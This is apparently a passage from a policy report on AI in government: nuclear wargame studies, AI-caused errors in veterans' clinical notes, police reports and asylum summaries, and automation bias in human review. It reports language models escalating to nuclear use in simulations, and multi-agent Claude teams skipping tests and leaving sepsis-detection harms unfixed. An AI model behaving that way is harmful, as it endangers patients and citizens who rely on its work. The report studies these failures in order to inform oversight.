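Critics say that such games reward dramatic moves, and the rules partly support this. In Payne's game, the side that chooses the more escalatory action gains territory, so conceding usually means losing it. In Touchent's, a launch wins immediately and civilian deaths don't affect the score. The rules don't determine every move, since GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in most games without a deadline even though it kept losing. But they make Payne's 95 per cent figure a poor guide to what a model would recommend if nuclear war had its real consequences.

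Models may also treat the exercise as fiction. Touchent presented the problem as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much the setting matters:

| GPT-5.2's task | How often it used or recommended using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Advise a real state, with five options | under 0.01% of answers |
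| Advise Alpha in the board game, with no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs, depending on position and language |
| Lead a country, without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Lead a country, with a deadline | 100% of games |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a game gives the model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it only one. Even so, they vary too widely to call this model generally "cautious" or "hawkish". If the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a game, that would still matter to governments, which use wargames to prepare for real crises.

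Elbaum and Panter argue that careful prompting can control escalation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 cut Mistral's average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

Their results show that default settings exaggerate the danger, at least for one small model. But they measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims, and an adviser that recommends restraint regardless of the facts isn't necessarily sound. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve the escalation score, an official who phrases a request differently may undo the improvement without realising it.

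Human players escalate too, but none of the three 2026 studies included human players for comparison. A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they *can* be. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research on wargames at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, which found that computer assistance made people play more rationally but also increased nuclear use.

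Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether a model that gives consistent answers to 43 per cent of prompts is less reliable than a panel of experts. Jensen and colleagues note that experts can disagree starkly. But a leader can hear experts disagree in the room, and won't see a model's inconsistency unless someone repeats the question.

### Who advises and who decides

Military planners already use language models. By 2024 the US Army and Marine Corps had adopted them to help with battle plans, and the Air Force had begun using them in wargaming, according to Shrivastava and colleagues. Elbaum and Panter describe tools being developed to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. In the Iran war, Claude ran inside the system that planned American strikes, though its exact role is disputed. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", Payne told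 Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. None of these accounts describes a leader following a model's advice in a nuclear crisis.

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have committed themselves, in varying terms, to leaving any decision on nuclear use to people, according to an Arms Control Association count cited by Jensen and colleagues. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, are not on the list. As summarised there, the commitments concern the final decision. A state could keep its promise and still use a model to summarise the intelligence, assess the enemy's intentions and draft the president's options. If the president saw only one run of the model, human control of the launch would not reveal that a second run might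 have left out the nuclear option.

The simulations measure only what models recommend under artificial conditions, and none of the 2026 studies tested the newest models. The simulations can't be used to estimate the probability of war, because that also depends on how often crises occur, how often leaders consult a model, how often they follow it and how the other side responds. But the results do give good reason to treat a single answer as one of several the model might give. Before such advice reaches a decision-maker, staff should ask the question several times, in different wordings and with and without the deadline, and pass on the full range of answers.

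## How do AI errors reach patients, claimants and suspects?

In health care, policing and welfare, AI errors mostly reach people through paperwork, such as a clinical note or an interview summary that an official later relies on. This kind of text can usually be checked against a record, such as a transcript or a list of football fixtures, unlike advice in a crisis. The documented cases differ in whether anyone checked, and in whether the people affected could find out that AI was involved.

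### Chat tools in veterans' clinics

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allows them to enter patient information. A clinician pastes in clinical details with a prompt, and the tool drafts a note or summarises the patient's care. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined this practice in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026). At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web, so their medical information was out of date. VA has since switched on web search in Copilot Chat.

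VA can't measure how often staff use the tools for patients, but interest is clearly high. An internal discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days, and two employees had built an application for sharing prompts. Inspectors found 135 prompts in it and classed 79 as clinical, of which 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for producing summaries and six for other tasks. Nobody at the centre checked the prompts or the text they produced. If a popular prompt failed to ask for a patient's allergies, for example, the same omission could spread to many clinics.

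The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues. It found a fabrication rate of 1.5 per cent, and 44 per cent of the fabrications were serious, meaning they might have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.5 per cent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 per cent of those omissions were serious. These rates imply about 0.7 serious fabrications and 0.6 serious omissions per 100 sentences. If errors were spread evenly, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in eight chance of containing a serious fabrication. The study tested a different system from VA's, so VA's rate could be higher or lower.

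VA also has no tag that marks a note as AI-written, so if it discovered that a prompt was faulty, it couldn't find and correct the notes the prompt had produced. Its patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is poor evidence of safety, because a safety manager may file an incident under what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, without knowing that a chat tool wrote the note that led to it. VA OIG identified a risk but no injured patient, and VA could hardly have found such a patient with the records it kept.

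### Why VA labelled one tool high-impact and not the others

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note. VA labelled the scribe high-impact, so it had to test the tool before use and monitor it afterwards. It didn't apply the label to the chat tools, because its AI leaders saw them as similar to search engines and considered each user responsible for checking the results.

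The inspectors called this comparison flawed. A search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a medical record. Most of the clinical prompts were for the same task the scribe performs. Another 17 were for summarising patient care, and VA also lists summarising clinical data as high-impact in its inventory. On that basis, 73 of the 79 clinical prompts were for tasks that VA treats as high-impact when a dedicated tool performs them.

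VA had some basis for its position. Staff also use the chat tools for emails and other harmless work, and under White House guidance, agencies must remove needless bureaucracy. One VA leader understood this as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". But the same guidance requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, and VA could have met both demands by labelling the clinical uses rather than the whole product. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, using standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and checking the output against the originals. Clinicians with patients waiting have less time for this, which is a reason for someone else to test the prompts in advance.

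In its May 2026 reply, VA's health service fully accepted two of the three recommendations and accepted the other, on defining permitted clinical uses, "in principle". It promised to finish all three by April 2027. The promised guidance will cover testing before deployment, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse. The service's patient safety centre, which had previously met only once with the office responsible for AI to discuss the technology, now sits on a committee that assesses AI. It also plans to add an AI category to the safety reporting system. That category will help only if the person reporting knows that AI was involved. The reply mentions "transparency mechanisms" but doesn't commit VA to tagging notes.

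Robles (2026) reports in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that VA is seeking a department-wide contract for the AI scribe. The inspectors' review doesn't measure how much time any of the tools save, so it can't show whether the benefit to patients outweighs the risk.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The decision lay with the city council, which relied on a Safety Advisory Group of police, officials and others. One of the police documents cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that Microsoft Copilot had made up.

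The order of events matters, because it limits how much harm the invented match can have done:

- **7 October:** Police briefed the group in person. The briefing was broadly accurate.
- **10 October:** A senior officer sent the group's chair a letter about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. It contained false claims, some of them from an AI search.
- **16 October:** The group decided to exclude the away fans.
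- **24 October:** The group met to reconsider, after ministers objected. Police gave it a longer written report, which repeated the false claims and added the West Ham match.
- **6 November:** The match went ahead without the Maccabi fans.

The invented match therefore can't have caused the original ban, though it may have helped to keep it in place. IOPC (2026), an update from Britain's police complaints body, makes this unclear by describing the 24 October report as having "underpinned the decision". The AI-generated claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more, because police sent them six days before the ban. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, reports that some of the key claims came from a Copilot query, but the evidence is confidential and the report doesn't specify which ones.

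People also made many of the mistakes. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies in the written police report and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The police report said that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers. The Dutch police told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". The police report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, the one person thrown into the water was a Maccabi fan.

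Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, favouring information that fitted what it already believed. That seems to explain the advice better than Copilot does. The force had other reasons to expect trouble, including reliable intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves, and it might well have recommended the ban without AI. But a force seeking support for its view is also unlikely to question a convenient search result.

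Checking Maccabi's past fixtures would have exposed the error. Not all of the report went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare it. The advisory group's chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" the group would place on it, but the group didn't check what it received.

The force took even longer to establish where the match had come from. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that it resulted from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he said that his force didn't use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, 80 days after the advisory group had discussed the report. The committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, because staff who knew about Copilot hadn't told him. According to the debate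 record on Parallel Parliament (2026), the committee's chair told the Commons that the force had been considering AI tools but hadn't yet authorised their use. As with VA's notes, readers of the report couldn't tell which sentences came from AI.

The force then suspended Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. By August the IOPC was investigating three officers, a staff member and Guildford, who had already left. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Its notices don't mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

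### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested two AI tools before adopting them and published the results. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for caseworkers. Its Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions about conditions in claimants' countries. Campaigners who obtained documents about the tools say both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

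The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots between May and December 2024. Caseworkers logged the time they spent on each case, with and without the AI tools.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
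| Main reported problem | 9% of summaries inaccurate or incomplete | 5% of users surveyed not confident in its accuracy |

The first saving implies that caseworkers spent about 49 minutes on a transcript instead of 72. That is a substantial benefit, especially for claimants who have waited a long time for a decision. But caseworkers reported the times themselves, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative.

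The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the faulty 9 per cent, so the pilot couldn't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad one. The evaluation also doesn't report how many decisions its reviewers sampled. Critics often mention that 23 per cent of users weren't fully confident in the summaries, but that was about six of the 26 people who answered the survey.

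A minister confirmed the 9 per cent figure on 20 April 2026 and said the summary tool was not yet in operational use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The tool went to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October report by the campaign group Open Rights Group. In ordinary use, no specialist removes the faulty summaries before caseworkers see them.

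The Home Office has since checked a small sample of 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from freedom of information replies that 139 passed and 45 failed. The results of the other 19 aren't explained. The failure rate in the sample was 22 per cent, and if the department chose the summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17 and 28 per cent.

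The error rate may be higher than in the pilot, as Open Rights Group concludes, but the two checks used different standards. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. In the later checks, a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a summary can't fail because of a low score for this. The newer test could therefore be stricter about usefulness and more lenient about omissions. An omission could matter a great deal, for instance if a summary left out the one threat that made it dangerous for the claimant to go home.

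The sample also covers only about three in every thousand summaries, according to Illingworth's estimate, which is based on the department's average of 17,515 cases a month. Open Rights Group gives the same proportion. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. If anything like a fifth of summaries are poor, most of them go unnoticed or unreported.

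The Home Office's main defence is that people decide the claims. A minister told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. However, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) says that caseworkers have no duty to check the AI summary against the transcript. Checking would have been slow in the pilot, because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

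Illingworth sees a contradiction in requiring caseworkers to read everything while claiming that the tool saves them 23 minutes of reviewing the transcript. Some of that time could be saved without skipping anything, because users told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, and a caseworker who already knows the outline can read the full text faster. But some of the saving may also come from skimming, and the evaluation can't separate the two. It used interviews to assess whether people relied too much on the tool, and people are poor judges of their own automation bias.

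None of these documents traces a wrongly refused claim to a summary. But the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it used AI, and they can't see the summary, although they can correct the interview record. A refused claimant can appeal, but probably won't know to argue that the caseworker relied on a faulty summary. According to EIN, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group suggests that claimants may have grounds to challenge decisions made with the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the borders inspector is considering whether to investigate and had already found that the effectiveness and reliability of one tool "varied".

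### Older failures without language models

The best-known welfare scandals involving automation came from much simpler technology. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, compared the income benefit claimants had reported with their annual tax records, spreading the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so the person appears to have had unreported income while on benefits and to owe money back.

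Australia had used computers to find such discrepancies since 2001, but staff had assessed each one by hand. Robodebt sent out debt letters without that check and raised more than half a million inaccurate debts, according to the technology publication Information Age. The software worked as designed. The fault lay in the rule it applied and in the decision to remove the staff who might have noticed the errors.

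In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back, often in full over a minor mistake. A risk-scoring system helped select applications for scrutiny and counted a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Harsh rules and officials then caused much of the harm. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

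Australia's benefits agency, Services Australia, piloted two machine-learning models in late 2024. The models learned patterns from past cases, unlike Robodebt's fixed rule, and passed their results to staff instead of sending letters to claimants. One model flagged disaster relief claims that might involve identity theft, so that staff could check them before payment. The other sorted a backlog of potential debts and picked out those likely to end with no debt, about 7 per cent of determinations. Officials told a Senate hearing covered by Information Age that managers gave these easier cases to junior staff.

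Mistakes by the debt model should do limited harm, because a person still reviews the case and the worst result is probably that a difficult case goes to a beginner. Mistakes by the fraud model could be more serious. If it wrongly flags someone whose house has flooded, the check may delay money they need urgently, even if an analyst later clears the claim.

Critics object to Services Australia's description of its models as "non-decision making". The digital rights advocate Asher Wolf told Information Age that predictions always involve decisions, such as whom to investigate. This is a fair point, given the harm from risk scores in the Netherlands. Justin Warren, who won a seven-year legal fight for Robodebt documents, wants evidence that the systems work. The agency wouldn't say what its fraud model associates with fraud or what data it learned from, arguing that this would reveal its methods.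 That justifies withholding the details from the public, but not from an independent auditor. In early 2025 the agency's chief executive said it was "a long, long way" from deploying anything. It gave no figures for accuracy or time saved, so neither its confidence nor the critics' fears are based on measured results.

### Who could have caught the errors

The cases differ most in how easily the people affected could discover and challenge a mistake:

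| Case | Kind of error | Who could have caught it | How long it lasted | Could those affected challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA chat tools | Possible fabrications and omissions | The clinician, or a patient who read the note | Unknown | Patients can ask for corrections, but nothing shows that AI wrote the note |
| West Midlands Police | An invented match, plus human exaggeration | Anyone who checked the fixtures | 80 days until the force admitted using AI | The advisory group reconsidered, but relied on the flawed report |
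| Asylum summaries | Inaccurate or incomplete summaries | The caseworker, or the claimant if shown the summary | In use since April 2026 | They can appeal a refusal, but can't see the summary |
| Robodebt | A wrong calculation rule | Staff with access to payslips | 2016 to 2019 | Yes, but they often had to prove their past income |
| Dutch benefits affair | Biased risk scores and harsh rules | Officials and courts | Years | Yes, but for years the courts accepted the strict rules |

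Robodebt did far more proven damage than any of the language models here, but every victim received a letter stating a sum that they could dispute and lawyers could compare with thousands of others. A poor AI summary may influence a decision without leaving such a record. A court can strike down a faulty rule for everyone at once, but it would have to examine faulty summaries case by case because each can be wrong in a different way.

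In most of these cases, the person best placed to catch the error was outside the office. A patient knows which medicines they take, a claimant knows what they said in the interview, and the Dutch police knew who had ended up in the canal. The Home Office already lets claimants correct the interview record, so it could send them the summary at the same time. This would add work, because many claimants would need a translation and some would dispute the emphasis as well as the facts. Answering them might take up much of the 23 minutes that the tool saves. Adding references to the transcript would take less work and let a caseworker check a doubtful sentence in seconds, but it wouldn't help them notice a fact that the summary left out.

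## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some AI errors, but the share varies too much for an agency to assume a figure without measuring it. In one experiment, some doctors had the right answer and then saw wrong AI advice. They kept their answer 92 per cent of the time when they thought the AI's sources didn't support the advice, but only 35 per cent of the time when the sources seemed convincing.

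Government policies still rely heavily on human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on". The public register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers assess benefit claims, stresses that the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this "a comforting but shaky reassurance".

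### Why people accept wrong answers

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions too readily. A caseworker makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. Staff may have made an error of omission before the Minab strike if they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

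People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

People are more prone to automation bias when a system rarely makes errors. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 cases in a row and found them all correct has learned that checking seldom finds an error.

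Checking an AI's answer also takes effort, especially when reviewers have no independent source to compare it with. People defer to AI more as its answers get harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure, though their estimates seemed further off when they had to hurry. That 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice changed a correct judgement.

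Fluent text probably makes wrong advice more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly. The idea that fear of blame makes officials defer to the software also rests more on argument than evidence. If an official wrongly overrules the software, a manager can question that personal decision, whereas an official who agrees with it can point to the software. The experiments below didn't penalise anyone for overruling the AI, so they can't show how much this fear matters in a real office.

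### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had a few seconds to answer, then saw advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew least were slightly inclined to reject it.

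In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar.

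The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The number of trials is roughly what one would expect if the analysis included every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the person's first answer. People who were already right and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

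The closest test to everyday government work involved 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave each of them 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone, while the rest saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had made right or wrong on purpose. The table covers the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion:

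| Difficulty | Correct answers without a chatbot | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong advice did the most damage on questions that caseworkers could usually have answered themselves. These figures imply that a chatbot has to be right about 81 per cent of the time to do more good than harm on easy questions, but only about 17 per cent of the time on hard ones. The 81 per cent figure is rough because only four questions were easy. Even so, an agency might do better to offer the chatbot only for hard questions.

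The caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). The researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools, so they had nothing to check the suggestions against. They might have caught more errors with a policy manual.

How well reviewers correct AI errors also depends on the kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, asked more than 1,300 Greek teachers to review schoolwork that had already been given a wrong mark. When the mark was too low, the teachers' final marks were 22 per cent further from the correct one if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a colleague had. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, explains that the teachers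 had a checklist showing which parts of each answer were correct. Giving reviewers something to check against therefore doesn't guarantee that they will correct an error. If benefits staff behave similarly, they will miss more wrongful refusals than wrongful payments, but nobody has shown that they do.

Professionals trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other half's after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors do worse with flawed advice than with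 none.

Other results are more reassuring. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) found no automation bias among 1,345 Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. In the study that opened this section, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), AI help raised 46 doctors' accuracy on skin conditions from 71 to 83 per cent. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones.

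### Sixty missed errors a month

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 200 of them (2 per cent) wrong. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of these errors, they correct 140 and miss 60.

The supplier then improves the model. If reviewers kept catching 70 per cent, halving the errors would halve the number that get through. But they may pay less attention as errors become rarer. The last two columns show what would happen if they did, using invented catch rates:

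| Cases the AI gets wrong | Errors a month | Missed if reviewers still catch 70% | Catch rate if attention falls | Missed if attention falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 70% | 60 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 10% | 9 |

In this example, the better model makes a quarter as many errors, but reviewers miss more than half as many as before. If the share of errors they caught fell to 40 per cent when the error rate halved, the public would gain nothing from the better model.

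It is unclear how far reviewers' attention falls. The caseworkers in Los Angeles agreed with a good chatbot about as often as with a bad one, and their rate of agreement didn't change noticeably during the test. But the test took them only about half an hour, so it is little evidence of how someone would do after reviewing similar cases for months.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct cases, they create 98 new errors, and the total after review is 158 instead of 60. At about 1.4 per cent, they create as many errors as they fix. This is a realistic worry, because caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time scored only 76 per cent, and would have done better to accept every suggestion. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report a fact-checking experiment in which people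 made less effort when the AI looked confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight.

### What improves review

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion is a popular remedy, and *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. A newer trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no clear benefit. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases either before or after seeing an AI's analysis. Those who judged first scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI first scored 85 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75 per cent. But the researchers didn't plant errors, and the AI alone scored 87 per cent, so doctors who deferred to it mostly gained. Judging first should help more when the AI is often wrong, and it at least leaves a record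 of what the official thought before seeing the AI's answer.

Requiring the AI to give sources can help or harm. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34 per cent if they didn't. But doctors also gave up correct answers more often when sources seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, in 15 of 23 cases compared with two of 25 when they didn't. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been more plausible anyway. An agency should probably ask the AI for the exact passage in the claimant's own file, since a genuine rule may not apply to that person.

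Agencies can measure the catch rate by planting errors, as many of these researchers did. An agency would mix 100 cases with known mistakes into the month's 10,000 and remove them before any decision took effect. If reviewers caught 70, the true rate would probably be between 61 and 79 per cent. The planted cases would also raise the share of wrong cases from 2 to 3 per cent, which might keep reviewers more alert. No government office appears to have trialled this, and it would work only if the planted mistakes resembled real ones.

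*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes cheaper checks, such as auditing random approvals and looking for officials who approve cases too fast to have read them or who never overrule the AI. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors, someone who reviews 500 cases a month should correct about seven. Correcting none would be very suspicious. But if the AI were wrong in only one case in 1,000, even a careful reviewer would find no errors in most months, and the agency would need to plant some to check whether reviewers were paying attention.

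Limits on caseload have the weakest evidence, although simple arithmetic shows why they may be needed. Five reviewers who each work 150 hours a month have four and a half minutes for each of the 10,000 cases. In the Home Office's pilot, caseworkers needed about 49 minutes for an asylum interview even with an AI summary. At that pace, the agency would need about 54 reviewers. No trial appears to have compared the number of errors caught at different caseloads, and the pathologists' results suggest that extra time alone may not stop people from following wrong advice.

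### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can help a human reviewer decide where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial tested the two additions together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light contributed.

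A second model, like the automatic checks on benefit claims, will miss any mistake it shares with the first. If it caught 70 per cent of the 60 errors that reviewers missed, 18 would remain. But if half of the 60 came from an outdated record that both models used, it would miss all 30 of those and, at the same 70 per cent rate, 9 of the other 30, leaving 39.

The second model shouldn't see the first answer before giving its own. Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them first and only 3 per cent of the time when it hadn't. An official could easily mistake this kind of agreement for independent confirmation.

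A team of AI agents may check less than an agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), an AI manager and eight AI programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers wanted the software to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but these goals conflicted. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for software built by a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

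Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Differences in whether any agent tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap. Each agent tended to stick to its own part of the job, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it. The researchers tested only Claude models, and they measured how teams balanced safety against cost, not how well the teams checked finished cases. Still, an agency that adds a second AI should decide who must act on its warnings, or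 staff and software may each leave the problem to the other.

For some work, AI adds little to a competent human check. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking whether social science results were reproducible. People with AI help did no better than people without it.

### Do staff lose the skill to check?

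Officials who stop doing a task themselves may get worse at noticing when a machine does it badly, because experience helps people catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from a supposed AI. When its suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20 per cent of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 46 per cent. Both groups scored around 80 per cent when the suggestion was right. If AI takes over the routine cases on which beginners learn, an agency may eventually have fewer people who can catch its mistakes.

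There is little direct evidence that this is happening in government. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, warns that AI tools can erode an agency's institutional knowledge, but the report surveys how agencies use the tools and doesn't test the same staff before and after they start using them. In medicine, *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces some of the warnings about trainees to opinion pieces and surveys. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which people given fluent AI help learned the least but felt they understood the subject well. That supports the worry about beginners more than the fear that experts will forget what they know.

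An agency with 10,000 cases a month could check whether its reviewers are losing skill by having them decide a random 200 of those cases without AI each month and comparing their accuracy from year to year. This would also preserve some ability to work by hand if the system failed. But with 20 reviewers, each would decide only ten of these cases a month, which may be too few to keep them in practice.

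## How does government data leak through staff use of AI tools?

Government employees can leak data by putting files into an AI tool when they have no right to do so. Checking only the tool's answer won't reveal the leak, because the answer can still be correct. Protected text can leave the department through a public chatbot, or an approved assistant can show it to colleagues who shouldn't see it. In both cases, the conversation usually creates another copy of the text.

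### Pasting into a public chatbot

Government data can leak when an employee uploads a file to a public chatbot, for example to get a spreadsheet summarised. The file is then on the provider's servers, outside the department's control, whether or not the employee uses the reply. *Caution* (2024), a warning from the Dutch privacy regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treats this as a data breach if the file contains personal data, because the chatbot company could gain access to that data without permission.

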